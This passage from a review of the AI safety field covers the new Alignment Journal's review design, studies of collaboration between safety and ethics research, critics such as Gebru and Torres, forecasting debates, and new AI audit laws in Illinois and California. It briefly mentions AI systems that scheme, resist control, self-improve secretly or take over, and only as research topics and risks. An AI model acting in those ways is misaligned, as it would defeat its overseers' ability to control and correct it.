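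ILIAD tried a simpler payment scale for its second proceedings: $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary, or about $850 a paper in total. First reports arrived promptly, but later replies were slower. The trial is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because the organisers had not yet paid anyone when they described it and the conference deadline may explain why the first reports were prompt.

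#### Abstracts written by reviewers

Most journals publish a paper without revealing what its reviewers thought of it. To help people decide whether to read a paper, the Alignment Journal plans to print a second abstract beside the author's, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work.

The founders published three examples of reviewers' abstracts from ILIAD's second proceedings. An anonymous reviewer called one paper's result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. The other two reviewers signed their abstracts. Daniel Herrmann warned that a paper on decision theory relied on strong assumptions and would suit some theories better than others, and Rif Saurous wrote that it was unclear how far to believe another paper's model of general intelligence. A non-specialist could learn much more from these abstracts than from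 knowing only that the papers were accepted.

Reviewer abstracts could help employers judge what a publication is worth as a credential. But the founders also plan awards for the best papers, so that they can keep the bar for acceptance fairly modest. They acknowledge that much of the prestige would then come from editors' choices, which would be less transparent and harder to appeal than reviewers' decisions.

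#### Automated tools

The journal will probably let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they take responsibility for their work. Its own tools would first help editors find errors that an expert can quickly confirm, such as a false statement or a flawed step in a proof. If the tools prove accurate, the journal might automatically return papers to their authors with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit after addressing any valid problems. This would save editors time, but authors would have to deal with any false alarms.

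Reviewers might also receive a report from a commercial AI service, at a cost of about $30. They would see it only after submitting their own reviews, so that it would not shape their first impressions. The founders know of no independent study that systematically compares these services with each other or with human reviewers.

### Who runs and pays for it

The journal has eight senior editors. Until it adopts formal governance, they decide together on its scope, which papers to accept and who becomes an editor. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, formerly of MIRI, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI. Another, Benjamin Van Roy, has posts at Stanford and Google DeepMind.

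Seven advisers give guidance but do not normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works at OpenAI and the University of Toronto. An adviser may also act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller amount. NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, has provided in-kind support. The journal is currently a project of Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs a fellowship in the field, but its organisers expect it to become independent.

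Under this arrangement authors pay no fees, but the journal depends on the kind of donors who already support AI safety. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors and a scientist at NTT Research, rejected taking money from AI companies because he thought it would not be worth the bias or the appearance of bias. He was more open to personal donations from their staff, though he had not thought much about them. He would like a broad base of funders and expects a successful journal to attract many.

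The journal refuses company money, but companies still have influence over it because some of its editors and advisers work for them. This will not matter for most papers, but the journal would need a clear rule on who may handle a paper that found a serious flaw in one company's safety method. Its policy on conflicts of interest was still undecided in April.

### The dispute over scope

When the founders announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would publish very abstract philosophy, including speculative work that was not yet clear even to its author. The commenter argued that most of the important questions about aligning highly capable AI are philosophical, because the subject still lacks basic concepts and data. On this view, a journal that insisted on proofs and experiments would favour the easier questions.

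Riedel replied that it was "a bit perilous" for a new technical journal to publish work in fields with less objective criteria. He said the boundaries of alignment were already contentious, and even a slight impression of softness could hurt the journal early on. The journal would also need a good editor for each subject to review it properly. Separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections might help, but he thought they would be hard to get right in a new journal.

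Riedel did not regard the question as settled. He wrote that there was no point in starting a journal if it excluded the work that mattered, and he suggested that someone who wanted philosophy in the journal compile a list of example papers to include. The commenter liked the idea but did not expect their own kind of work to qualify, and Riedel's reply gave them little reason to think it would.

Riedel's fear that the journal will look soft is plausible, since Krueger found that loose claims on LessWrong had already damaged the field's reputation among academics. But the fear is about how outsiders might see the journal, not whether philosophical papers are worse. Riedel conceded this when he pointed out that judgements of importance are subjective even in pure mathematics. If the founders choose papers partly to reassure sceptical academics, they may reproduce the conservatism they dislike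 in other journals.

The scope announced in September is broader than this exchange suggested. It includes decision theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether any are true. A paper need not contain a theorem, but a conceptual argument must be "precise enough to be wrong". The paper's importance must not depend on any particular model or set of test questions. These requirements exclude the exploratory work the commenter had in mind, but a philosopher with a clear argument could qualify.

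The journal is stricter about some other kinds of work. Its editors will reject papers without review if they only present a new benchmark, report an evaluation of a model's abilities, or describe what researchers found inside a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish. These rules would exclude much of the field's current experimental research. The journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in advanced systems, along with counterexamples and refutations of published results. The founders said earlier that they did not plan to publish replications of experiments at first, so the journal will initially do little about the shortage of independent replications that Navaie found.

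The journal is also unlikely, for now, to review papers on the societal impacts, ethics or governance of AI. It may therefore publish a paper on whether moral claims can be true but reject one on who chooses the values in a real system. The founders' practical reason is fair, since none of the senior editors named above specialises mainly in these subjects. But editors recruit people they know, and authors send work where they expect a good reading, so a scope set by the first editors' expertise can easily become permanent.

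Such papers can be published elsewhere. The IASEAI proceedings publish work on ethics and governance. Security research, which the journal is also unlikely to review, fits ACM Transactions on AI Security and Privacy, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Formal work in decision theory or ethics could also go to a free journal that opened in August, according to LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026).

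How the journal's scope affects critics depends on their objection. A proof that a popular safety method fails, such as the one in the debate paper, fits the scope very well. A sceptic could also submit a precise argument that the usual case for extreme risk is invalid. But accepted papers must be among the most valuable things that at least some alignment researchers could read now, so the sceptic would have to satisfy alignment researchers. The editors would probably return an essay arguing that the field should have different priorities without sending it for review.

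### Would the reviews be any better?

A specialist journal could end up asking members of a small community to review each other's work. The debate paper shows this risk, because Christiano and Irving, who both advise the journal, helped to invent the method. They would not normally handle the paper, but editors looking for experts on debate would find many of the two advisers' past colleagues.

The founders want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and would normally invite at most one reviewer the author suggests. Open calls for volunteers should also help, since an outsider who spots a flaw could offer to review the paper without knowing an editor. The editors would still decide whether a volunteer was qualified. SciPost Physics, a fairly new journal, already invites researchers to submit reports on any paper under review.

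Language models may help editors find reviewers they do not know. Standard matching software relies largely on citations to determine which topics are related. If two groups study the same problem in different words and never cite each other, the software may treat them as unrelated, whereas a language model might detect the similarity. So far the founders have only encouraging anecdotes to support this. They have promised to publish data on the review process, which could include how many reviewers came from outside AI safety.

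Reviewers from other disciplines would make it more likely that someone notices a rediscovered theorem or a statistical mistake. They might do less to challenge the field's premises, because the journal asks them to judge a paper by its value to alignment researchers. Reviewers will also know who wrote each paper, because the founders think preprints and AI make anonymity hopeless. The Journal of Mathematical Philosophy hides authors' names from reviewers anyway. This protection is imperfect, but it would probably help an unknown author more than a famous one.

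Some reviewers may soften their criticism if the journal will later publish their names. Junior researchers have the most to lose, particularly in a field where a job can depend on one senior person's recommendation. The founders' answer is to keep reviewers' names secret during the review, and permanently if the paper is rejected, with exceptions in unusual cases.

That protection is incomplete, because a reviewer who recommends rejection stays anonymous if the other reviewers agree, but the journal names them by default if the editor accepts the paper anyway. Although the discussion stays confidential, the author would know that this person was one of the reviewers and might guess which reports they wrote. A cautious junior reviewer could avoid the risk by writing a milder report or declining to review. Letting any reviewer stay permanently anonymous on request would largely solve this,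 though readers would learn less about who had checked the work.

The public abstracts carry a similar risk. Their writers must keep a respectful tone and avoid overall verdicts, and the author can withdraw the paper if the two sides cannot agree on the wording. Editors will want to avoid such a late withdrawal, which gives the author some bargaining power. The evidence so far is moderately reassuring. Among the three published examples, both signed abstracts contain serious criticism, and ILIAD's organisers reported very little conflict over wording. But the founders chose these examples to show the format at its best. The examples also come from accepted papers, so they cannot show how candid reviewers are about bad ones.

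If the journal rejects a paper, its authors may publish the discussion, which helps those who think a reviewer treated them unfairly. Reviewers may also publish their own comments. If neither does, the public learns only that a paper was under review and never appeared.

Publishing quickly will be hard. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but does not expect to do so at first. ILIAD took more than eight months to process nine papers, though its reviewers were unpaid and its organisers had other priorities. The journal has dedicated staff, but it also needs reviewers to deliver their first reports on time and reply quickly to authors.

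Delay does less harm here than it would have before preprints, because other researchers can use the debate paper while reviewers are still checking it. But its author still needs the publication in time for job applications, and people may build on a flawed proof for months before anyone finds the mistake. The journal's narrow scope makes delay less of a problem, because a theorem about debate will matter for as long as people consider using the method, while an evaluation of one company's latest model may be out of date within months.

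## Which critics does the field hear?

Researchers show that they have heard their critics by writing papers with them, answering their arguments or changing how they work. The evidence is best for critics from AI ethics, because several teams have counted joint papers and citations between AI ethics and AI safety. For sceptics of extreme risk and critics inside the field, the evidence is mainly public exchanges and interviews.

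### Do safety and ethics researchers write papers together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, but did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

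The same terms determined the labels. A paper was labelled safety if it matched only safety terms, ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5%). Each author's label came from applying the same rule to all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one group. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers in 68.2% of theirs.

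These percentages probably leave out the people who cross the divide most often. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 2,328 (51%) were mixed, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these authors. The three percentages agree to the decimal place if every collaboration was between two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either dropped mixed authors or assigned each to one side. If they dropped them, the 83.1% describes only the half of the network that was least likely to work with the other field.

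But an author could easily be classed as mixed. The safety terms include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics terms include "transparency", so someone who validates a method for reducing bias could count as mixed without having read any safety research. The 51% is therefore no better evidence of contact than the 83.1% is of separation.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. Their abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results table measures authors instead, and shows that the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In any large network of co-authors, most chains pass through a few people, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics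 in particular.

The distance between researchers is better evidence of a gap. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. Part of this gap arises because AI ethics is itself so spread out. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

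People write papers with their supervisors, nearby colleagues and anyone who has the skills a project needs, so groups that don't write together aren't necessarily hostile to each other. An interpretability researcher and a lawyer who studies hiring software may admire each other's work but have no project in common. They may also read and cite each other, which a map of co-authors would not show.

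### What do the papers say about each other?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the text of 3,555 papers to find out whether AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other's ideas. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two specialist conferences. The 1,780 safety papers, which included preprints, came from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields, and they treated low scores on both measures as disengagement.

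| Type of engagement | Engages with the other field? | Combines both fields' concerns? | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show a refusal. A paper on recognising blurred images would get the lowest scores because it has no reason to discuss AI ethics. Many of the papers they class as disengaged are probably like this.

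About 40% of safety papers mention ethics and 25% of ethics papers mention safety, usually only in passing. Among papers that mention the other field, about 5% on each side bridge the two, but ethics papers are six times as likely to confront the other field (5.5% against 0.9%). In the whole sample, about 26 ethics papers reject safety's framing, while only six safety papers reject that of ethics. An ethics researcher who attacks AI safety in print is therefore more likely to get a passing mention than a reply.

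The percentages make these categories look more exact than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. Agreement was modest at first and improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They checked only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers that the model classified as disengaged, so the table may be missing some examples of real engagement.

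The two fields engage with each other most directly on how to align AI systems with human values. About 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Researchers who bridge the fields use safety methods, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study whose values it should follow. Their opponents doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. None of the bridging papers is about robustness, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Engagement is most common on subjects where each field needs something from the other, which supports the explanation that most researchers who don't engage with the other field don't need its work for their own.

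### When silence is costly

The field's silence toward critics does more harm when they have found a fault in its own methods. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute give examples. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (6.0%). Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

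That result follows partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, like the one in AI companies' risk frameworks, and assigned most research on social bias to ethics. They acknowledge this, so they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary, whatever its label. Of 254 papers about race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

Some of the others studied safety measures and found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, particularly speakers of African American English. Their authors presented this work as ethics, so someone building a better filter could easily miss it, despite needing to know about the problem. This is the clearest evidence that the boundary between the fields causes practical problems. It does not show that anyone in AI safety rejected the papers, since authors choose their own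 terms and venues.

Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that whether a harm counts as catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it. Their counts also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers who study models in isolation tend to overlook every kind of victim. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, and about 1% use evidence from participants. Safety researchers publish little about catastrophe at these conferences either, as only 28 of their papers are about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling AI systems that may resist control. Silva and Oduro would reply that studying models in isolation is itself the problem, because others have documented harm to Black communities by studying real people and deployed systems.

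### Who counts as a member?

*AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), gives a very different picture of AI safety because it uses a wider definition. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and selected 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that makes a system unreliable. Only a few discussed existential risk directly.

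Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety's close association with existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. The association may also turn people who doubt the extreme forecasts against safety measures they would otherwise support. The two researchers would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety work that engineers do on aircraft and medicines.

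The review's method favoured a broad picture. It searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of research on reliable machine learning. It also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Each included paper had to express a clear need for safe AI, but its authors may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety. The review shows that a lot of safety research exists outside the community that started on the forums, but not whether that community would welcome the people who do it.

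These authors would belong to the field under the simple definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, which covers any work that aims to prevent harm from AI, but the field's narrower habits often exclude them. This choice of definition affects how the field treats criticism. Suppose someone who audits hiring software complains that AI safety neglects discrimination. Under the simple definition, she is a colleague who disagrees about priorities, and others in the field owe her an answer. They can politely ignore her if they follow the narrower habits and treat her as an outsider.

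A new definition would not by itself give her any influence, because influence in the field comes from posts, grants and invitations to review. A fellowship could adopt the broad definition and still prefer applicants who put catastrophic risks first, as MATS may do through its ranking question.

Some critics do not want to join the field. Silva and Oduro worry that people will use their findings to argue for absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms. Others, such as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, call the choice between two camps a false binary and suggest ways for individuals to avoid an "us-vs-them" conflict. Kasirzadeh is hard to place in either camp. She has criticised the field's narrow image and now has a post at Google DeepMind as well as at Carnegie Mellon University.

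### The argument of Gebru and Torres

The harshest well-known criticism of the field comes from Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped expose racial and gender bias in face analysis software. Their paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle appeared in the same 2024 issue of First Monday as Ahmed's research on epistemic culture. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, Gebru and Torres trace much of AI safety's intellectual ancestry through these movements to eugenics and its ranking of people by intelligence.

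Even if this history is right, we cannot infer from it whether people can control advanced AI. Someone could accept the technical arguments for worrying about AI and reject all seven movements. The history is also a poor guide to what individuals think. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the belief that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist as an example of the crude stories that persist when the two fields ignore each other.

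Gebru and Torres also object to how the field weighs harms. If what matters most is the survival of humanity and its future, harm to one group never counts as existential, however severe. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reasoned this way in an interview that Silva and Oduro cite. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, no other issue matters.

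Tegmark's reply has some force, since people who suffer discrimination today would die in a global catastrophe too. But it depends on how likely that catastrophe is and on whether work on one problem takes resources from the other. Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that it does. The publication record offers weak evidence against that claim. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and remained between 5% and 7% of the total while safety grew. At the general machine learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. These figures don't measure money or politicians' attention, which the critics mainly fear losing.

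Gebru and Torres also argue that fear of a dangerous superintelligence has driven the people who hold it to try to build one first, and this claim has more support inside the field. Five of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and concern about safety had played a part in founding all three. One of them, Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change. He saw the same problem as Gebru and Torres, but was less sure than they were about how far the comparison held.

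Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a product with a defined purpose but cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks. Companies do test their models for particular dangerous abilities, which answers part of the objection, but these tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A safety researcher could take this argument seriously without accepting any of the paper's claims about eugenics.

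### Sceptics who make forecasts

Two widely read pieces from April 2025 disagreed about how quickly AI would change the world. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues expected AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to bring gradual economic growth, as earlier inventions did.

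The two teams then made an unusual effort to understand each other. Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan, and Lifland debated Kapoor. In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

Both teams agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that nobody had solved alignment. They did not want AI systems to control critical infrastructure on their own. They wanted developers to be more open and to accept independent audits, and they wanted governments to get better at tracking what the companies were doing. They also considered secret, unmonitored self-improvement by AI systems dangerous.

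Their remaining disagreements are substantial. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six claims that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy once it exists.
- There are strict limits on how fast AI can progress.
- Superintelligence is either close to meaningless or impossible.
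- Controlling AI systems can reduce the risk sufficiently, even without alignment.
- Society can put speculative risks in a separate category and give them lower priority.
- Society should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

Both teams in the dispute over control think that alignment is unsolved, but they disagree about what follows from that. For people who believe that monitoring and restrictions would be enough, it is a reason to improve them, while for people who don't, it is a reason to stop companies from building the most advanced systems until someone solves alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

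Kapoor and Narayanan have nevertheless had a serious hearing, and not only from their opponents. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists both as authors, alongside many prominent safety researchers. They offer a rival forecast and specific policies, which their opponents can answer directly. Critics who see the fear of machine dominance as a cultural product are in a harder position, because a debate about dates and probabilities leaves out their main point. The exchange is good evidence that the field listens to sceptics who argue in its own terms, but one example cannot show how it treats other critics.

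### How much do insiders disagree?

The 2023–24 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, show how much people with a common cause can disagree. Seven of the 17 experts broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one favoured a pause.

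The counts are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone. The sample also excluded the extremes, since everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised MIRI's work.

When asked about the field's mistakes, nine interviewees complained of too much abstract theory, mainly in the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Turner, for example, objected to reasoning from loose analogies without looking for ways to test it. Eight thought the field was too insular, and two of these said it had dismissed AI ethics researchers too quickly. Four worried that people deferred too much to a few leading figures. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thought the AI safety community might well have done more harm than good.

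The field has since moved in the direction some of these critics wanted. Interviewees who complained about theoretical research were already more positive about the growing number of experiments. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work because there had been no capable models to study at the time, but he agreed that experiments were now the better choice. Three people said that the field had long underestimated public opinion and government policy. By McAleese's count, almost half of the field's staff now work on policy, governance or advocacy.

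These changes would probably have happened without the criticism. Better models made experiments easier, and the success of ChatGPT made politicians interested in AI. Nothing similar encouraged the field to act on complaints about its closeness to AI companies. Companies now supply mentors to fellowships and can offer researchers access to models that few others have, so the field has more reason to stay close to them than it did in 2023. Insiders may find it easiest to get changes that money and technology already favour.

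The proportions may be quite different today, so the interviews' most lasting finding is probably how much of the disagreement was private. The interviewer began the project because many opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunch conversations. Newcomers may mistake the lack of public disagreement for consensus and defer to it.

### Do funders and employers discourage dissent?

The evidence is much stronger for employers than for funders. The best-known case is Gebru's. According to Silva and Oduro, Google fired her over a paper about the risks of large language models, though Google maintained that she had resigned. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company vetted researchers' drafts. Three interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field was too close to the leading companies. The interviewer added that some employees' contracts limit what they can say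 about a company even after they leave, in some cases for life.

Employers can also influence researchers without threatening them. A researcher at a company racing to build advanced AI has a reason, often financial, to believe that the company should win. Gleave recommended that the field have more independent voices, for example in universities, and be more willing to criticise companies that do too little for safety.

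The belief that funders silence critics is mostly conjecture. The field has so few donors that someone who needs next year's grant has an obvious reason to be careful about dissenting. Richard Ngo said in his interview that AI safety employers and funders favour people who are already worried about AI risk. But neither the interviews nor Transformer's article about insularity describes a funder that withdrew money from someone for dissenting.

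Transformer has nonetheless criticised its own main funder. The interviewees attacked their own field by name, though some worked for organisations that rely on grants. Silva did most of the work on *Whose Safety?* during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Critics can also find money elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences and British public research funds paid for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review.

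The lack of known cases of grantmakers punishing critics is only weak evidence that dissent is safe, because grantmakers rarely need to punish anyone. If they mostly fund people who share their priorities, they will usually reject applicants with different ones, who may then leave the field. Such a rejection looks the same whether the proposal was weak or unwelcome. People who already have grants may also keep their doubts to themselves, which leaves no record.

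Funders could find out how common this is by asking reviewers to rate pairs of equally good proposals that reach opposite conclusions about the funder's favourite research. A simpler option would be an anonymous survey, run by someone who gives no grants, that asks researchers whether they have held back a criticism in the past year, whom it concerned and what they feared losing.

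## Who is becoming qualified to audit AI companies?

Most people who criticise an AI company do so by choice, and some of them risk their careers. Laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 will make it some people's job to look for faults in these companies, usually for a fee that the company pays.

Auditing AI companies is part of AI assurance, the work of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems and the companies that make them. A legal duty to undergo audits can create a profession because someone has to decide who counts as an auditor. Firms that want the business then hire people who fit the definition, and other organisations sell training to those people. Privacy laws had a similar effect, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) wants to avoid another shortage of qualified people. It expects AI governance to need hundreds of thousands and wants to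 train them before the laws arrive. But privacy staff mostly help their own organisation to comply, whereas an auditor must be free to report that a company has failed to comply.

### What do people in the trade think?

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI systems, write technical standards, or train and certify others. The study was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both research technology policy.

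The interviewees expected regulation and the market to push the occupation towards professional status. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent bias audits of software that helps employers make hiring decisions. Even without such a law, a company may pay for an assessment to reassure customers and investors. Groves and colleagues gave these commercial motives a lot of attention because they wrote when governments were turning against regulation. The market can achieve a good deal without regulation. Britain has no general AI law, but by one estimate more than 500 companies there sell AI assurance products or services, and about 80 specialise in it.

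Interviewees agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, and that a team should do the work because one person rarely has all three. They agreed on little else. Those with a background in financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for a precisely defined procedure, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

Skills may not transfer well from one kind of system to another. Auditors have fairly settled methods for checking a conventional hiring tool for bias, but they need different expertise to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. One practitioner described the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with little supervision, as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

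Several interviewees worried about weak standards. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A tool that picked candidates at random would tend to score close to 1, which looks ideal, though the tool would be useless to the employer. Some interviewees still considered the law a good start because it helped normalise audits. Others feared that even a short period under a poor standard would reduce audits to an empty formality and discredit the people who perform them.

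ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, drew a similar complaint. A company can meet many of its criteria just by having a certain process, however superficial. One auditor said the gap between the least and the most a company could do to comply was so wide that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Such loose standards are a problem for IAPP's plan to train people early, because early courses can only teach the standards that already exist.

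A certification scheme that is narrow or requires practical experience can also exclude newcomers, but employers learn little from a broad one. One interviewee suggested separate levels for beginners and experienced auditors. Groves and colleagues warn that people with other motives could capture the industry unless a trusted public body oversees certification. Many of their interviewees thought their own organisation was the best one to certify auditors, which illustrates the danger.

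*Going pro?* makes seven recommendations:

- Practitioners should separate the skills that every auditor needs from those needed for particular contexts.
- Certificates should consist of modules, so that people can specialise.
- Policymakers should promote training in relevant skills.
- Standards bodies should write both general standards and specialised ones.
- Efforts to professionalise assurance should encourage its use by organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it.
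- Standards and training should show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability.
- The industry should develop strong professional norms and an ethical culture.

The appeal to clients' business priorities makes sense where no law requires an audit, but it can compromise an auditor's independence. A clean report is usually worth more to a client than a critical one, so an auditor who sells assurance as good for business has a reason to write clean reports.

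Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements but not how common each view is. Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification would help, but some had a stake in providing it.

### What does a certificate prove?

BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association for Algorithm Auditors offers courses and codes of conduct. IAPP has developed a certificate in AI governance, drawing on its experience of training privacy staff.

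Groves and colleagues distinguish training in AI governance, which is broad and includes policy and regulation, from training in assurance, which focuses on measuring systems and checking claims about them. They cite IAPP's course as an example of one designed for people who work inside companies. Its graduates should be useful in an audit of whether a company follows its procedures, but a certificate in governance is poor evidence that someone can design a test for a dangerous ability, run it on a frontier model and interpret the result.

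A client who cannot judge auditors may not be able to judge their certificates either. Experienced auditors with plenty of work have little reason to get certified, and if they don't, clients may see a certificate as a sign of inexperience. Certificates can also go out of date quickly when models or laws change.

The new laws in Illinois and California do not require auditors to hold any certificate. California only asks them to list the ones they have. For now, an auditor's track record and staff will probably matter more.

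### What do the new laws require?

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work. In September California enacted AB 1405, which regulates auditors, and SB 813, under which the state will recognise expert organisations that assess AI.

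| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies have an audit? | Yes, large frontier developers must have one every year from 2028 | No, but it governs audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law | No |
| Who may audit? | A third party with demonstrated competence | Anyone registered with the state, from 2029 | Any AI auditor may apply for recognition, including universities and non-profits |
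| What does independence require? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no auditing of one's own work and no job talks during the audit | No dependence on the company's management or operations, and freedom from its control |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified, but reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict | The company may pay market rates, whatever the result |
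| Who can be struck off? | The audit rules include no procedure for this | Registered auditors who break the rules | Recognised organisations, under procedures due by 2028 |

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important lapses and assesses the developer's internal controls.

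The auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the promises were good enough, so a company with a modest framework may pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

To qualify, an auditor needs experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet this test by hiring a few specialists. The rule creates legal demand for AI safety researchers but doesn't define their expertise, so auditors are left to judge it by the fellowships, publications and references the field already uses. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers clarified auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

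Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But a developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The report must name the people who carried out the audit, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest.

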